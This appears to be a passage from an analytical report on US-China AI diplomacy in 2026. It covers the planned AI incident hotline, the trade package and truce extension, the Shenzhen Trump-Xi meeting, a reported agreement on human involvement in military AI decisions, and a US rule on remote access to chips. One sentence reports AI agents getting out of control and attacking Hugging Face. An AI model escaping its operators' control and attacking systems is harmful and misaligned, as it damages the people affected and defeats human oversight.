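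On 28 September, Beijing called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). By then China had publicly accepted both the dialogue and the channel, but it had published no more detail than the White House about how the channel would work.

### The trade package

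The trade results were larger and more specific, although much of the package was also unfinished. The table compares the two governments' summaries.

| Subject | White House fact sheet | China's list |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Established, as the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | Agreement to establish it, as the "AI Dialogue" |
| AI incidents | Agreement to establish a communication channel | The same |
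| Tariffs | Consensus on recommendations for better treatment of $30 billion of goods each way | An arrangement for a $30 billion reciprocal reduction |
| Joint bodies | Board of Trade and Board of Investment put into operation | Board of Trade "and other mechanisms" |
| Coal | China plans to import at least 10 million tonnes in both 2027 and 2028 | Not listed |
| Critical minerals | Continued work on US concerns about shortages | Not listed |

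The two leaders had discussed the $30 billion of tariff cuts in May. By September their officials had produced recommendations, but neither government had yet lowered a tariff. The Board of Trade had also launched a working group on barriers to farm trade, where American exporters could raise complaints.

On critical minerals, the White House set the aim of "ensuring shipment levels return to appropriate levels", but did not say what level was appropriate or when China would reach it. China left minerals off its list, so the two governments' accounts of the subject differed, as they had after Kuala Lumpur and Beijing. China's intention to buy coal also appears only in the American text, but customs figures will eventually show whether it bought the coal.

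On AI, by contrast, the two governments published nearly identical commitments. They could agree partly because they were committing to so little. The AI channel has no opening date and no published rules, so no one can check progress on it the way an importer can check whether a tariff has fallen.

### The extension of the truce

The leaders also extended the trade truce by two months, from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. China's list refers only to "the extension of the outcomes" of the Kuala Lumpur talks and gives no date.

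Shortly after the New York talks, CNBC asked Bessent about the November deadline. He said the negotiators had discussed it but did not clearly say they had agreed to extend it. By the day of the summit, he was announcing the new date.

The two-month extension was short compared with the original year. It moved the deadline past two more planned meetings between Trump and Xi, at the APEC summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen in November and the G20 summit in Miami in December. The presidents could therefore negotiate a longer arrangement themselves, but the AI talks would again take place while the two sides bargained over tariffs and minerals.

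### Bessent's description of the channel

Most of the later detail about the channel came from Bessent. In the same CNBC interview, he said that he and Vice Premier He had agreed on a formal dialogue that would include an emergency hotline for AI incidents, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026). Senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and how to communicate during an incident. Bessent wanted them to start work on protocols so that both sides would share an understanding of the main risks.

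Bessent also commented on a recent attack on Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI tools, by AI agents that had got out of control. He held OpenAI's management responsible, not the agents, and said that the laboratories had to answer for their own conduct and could slow down at any time. If companies are responsible for their agents, it would make sense for them to report incidents to the government first, but holding a company responsible afterwards does not ensure that it warns anyone in time.

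Bessent returned to the subject on 10 November in a speech at the National Committee on US-China Relations' anniversary dinner in New York. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), he said that Trump had directed the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He added that the governments had agreed to set up a direct line to warn each other about serious incidents.

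He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command of this technology". In May he had talked of spreading American practices to the world. "Exchange" suggests a more equal arrangement, which China would find easier to accept. Sharing test methods would also make the channel more useful, because officials who know how the other country tests its models can better judge a report that a model has failed.

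China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner and called for more cooperation on trade, technology and culture. *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a Phoenix TV report, describes the channel as something Bessent hoped to build with China. English reports say the two sides had agreed to establish it. These accounts are consistent, since in both the channel had not yet been set up.

A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported Bessent's view that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents "involving its models". This partly answers some design questions the September proposal left open. "Serious" sets a vague threshold, and "prompt" implies urgency but sets no deadline. "Its models" suggests that the country where a model was developed would send the warning.

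That last point works well when an American company loses control of its own agent, but less well for open-weight models. If criminals in a third country downloaded a Chinese model and used it to attack an American bank, the model's developer might not know who was running it, and the bank would probably notice the attack first. American officials would then need to ask China about the model's abilities and weaknesses, so the channel would have to carry questions as well as warnings.

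EconoTimes found that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Officials cannot send a first message until they know which office in the other country will answer, and the person who answers needs to know whether to call the engineers, the security services or the president.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the APEC summit. They had many other subjects to discuss, including farm purchases, Taiwan and Iran, which left little time for AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting despite new friction over chips. It also quotes George Chen of The Asia Group, who thought farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or semiconductor controls, and that the two sides might build trust by starting with something easy.

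China's readout, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), includes a short remark on AI from each leader. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence" (超级智能). Xinhua kept Trump's preferred term in reporting his remarks but used the ordinary Chinese term for AI in Xi's. The readout does not mention the communication channel.

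The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan to carry out their earlier understandings. Xi added that communication between the two countries' teams needed to keep pace. Xinhua does not say what the plan will contain, though it would be a natural place to name the offices that run the channel.

Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for coordination between the two countries on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026) adds that Trump wanted AI's "bad elements" managed carefully. A bilateral warning channel fits Trump's position better than a treaty or an international regulator would, because it leaves each government free to set its own rules.

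The main AI news came from Bessent after he returned to Washington. On 20 November he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions using AI, and he counted this among the trip's major achievements (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go further than the understanding Biden and Xi reached in Lima in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons.

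Bessent first described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" and then "major military actions". The difference would matter a great deal for a ship's defences, for example, which may need to fire at an incoming missile faster than a sailor can approve the shot. The broader wording would seem to rule out leaving that decision to an AI system, while the narrower wording might allow it. China's readout mentions human control of AI in general, as Xi's view, but does not report an agreement on military decisions, so for now the evidence for one is Bessent's account.

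Bessent called the trade discussion "robust" but gave no specifics. American officials had warned beforehand that the trip would not produce an announcement on the $30 billion of tariff cuts. The Board of Trade had held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November, seven weeks after the White House announced that it was in operation, and its farm working group was due to meet soon.

### The rule on remote access to chips

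On Monday 16 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

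The rule closes a gap in the older controls, which restricted the chips Chinese companies could buy but did not stop them from renting the same chips in data centres abroad, for example in South-East Asia, and using them over the internet. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

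Bessent supported the new policy. He told CNBC that the "proper chip restrictions" would be in place and that remote access "has been curtailed". Nvidia's H200, which he called a second-tier chip, remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, because Trump had taken a "very firm line". He said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s as China tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

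Bessent also played down the differences over chip restrictions that he had earlier described between the Treasury and Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department, saying that everyone was committed to following Trump's instructions. If the two departments disagree, he may not be able to tell the Chinese side with confidence what the next chip rule will contain.

The timing is good evidence that the United States had not made the "chips for safety" deal feared by the Carnegie Endowment, at least by late November. The administration tightened its controls just before a meeting at which Bessent hoped to advance the AI dialogue, and there is no public sign that it offered to relax them in return for the channel. Chris McGuire had recommended a similar approach, combining a narrow dialogue on safety with stricter controls.

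It is harder to tell whether China kept the two subjects apart. On 12 November, before the new rule, a China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), complained that Washington promoted cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China, but it still supported dialogue. Xi also supported dialogue in Shenzhen, after the Commerce Department had acted, and Xinhua's readout contains no explicit complaint about chips. China may have decided that AI safety was worth discussing anyway, or may have been saving its objections for the trade negotiators. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new restrictions as a test of the improved relationship.

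In the CNBC interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. The channel is supposed to help with this kind of danger, but it depends on China reporting problems with its models to a government that cites those problems as a reason to stay ahead. Chinese officials could reasonably worry that the US would use an honest warning to justify another chip rule.

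### The November dialogue and the next deadlines

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue planned for November took place. The Korea Times suggested in September that the White House's "next exchange" meant the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the dialogue did take place, since Trump and Xi both raised AI there. Vice Premier He attended the meeting and Bessent travelled to China for it, so the two men who led the New York talks also had a chance to talk.

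But a few remarks in a one-hour meeting would not be much of a second session, and Bessent had promised more, including an exchange of testing practices. China did not seem to regard the matter as finished five days later, on 24 November, when Caixin published Abiri's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). A photo caption with the article still described the next dialogue as set for November and did not mention that it had happened. A session could still have taken place in the last six days of the month, but neither government is known to have announced one.

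Gilad Abiri, who wrote the article, argued that after incident notification the two countries should discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's plan to compare testing practices would be a start, but Abiri meant obligations on companies, which Trump has been reluctant to impose. A government that required tests before release would also learn about dangerous models earlier and have more to tell the other side.

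On 17 November the channel's staffing and procedures were still not public, and the reports from Shenzhen gave no details of either. As of early December, there was no public evidence that the channel was open or that either government had used it.

The tariff cuts and the truce now depend mainly on the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet again. The truce expires less than a month later, on 10 January. Chip policy may change sooner. On 3 December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026).
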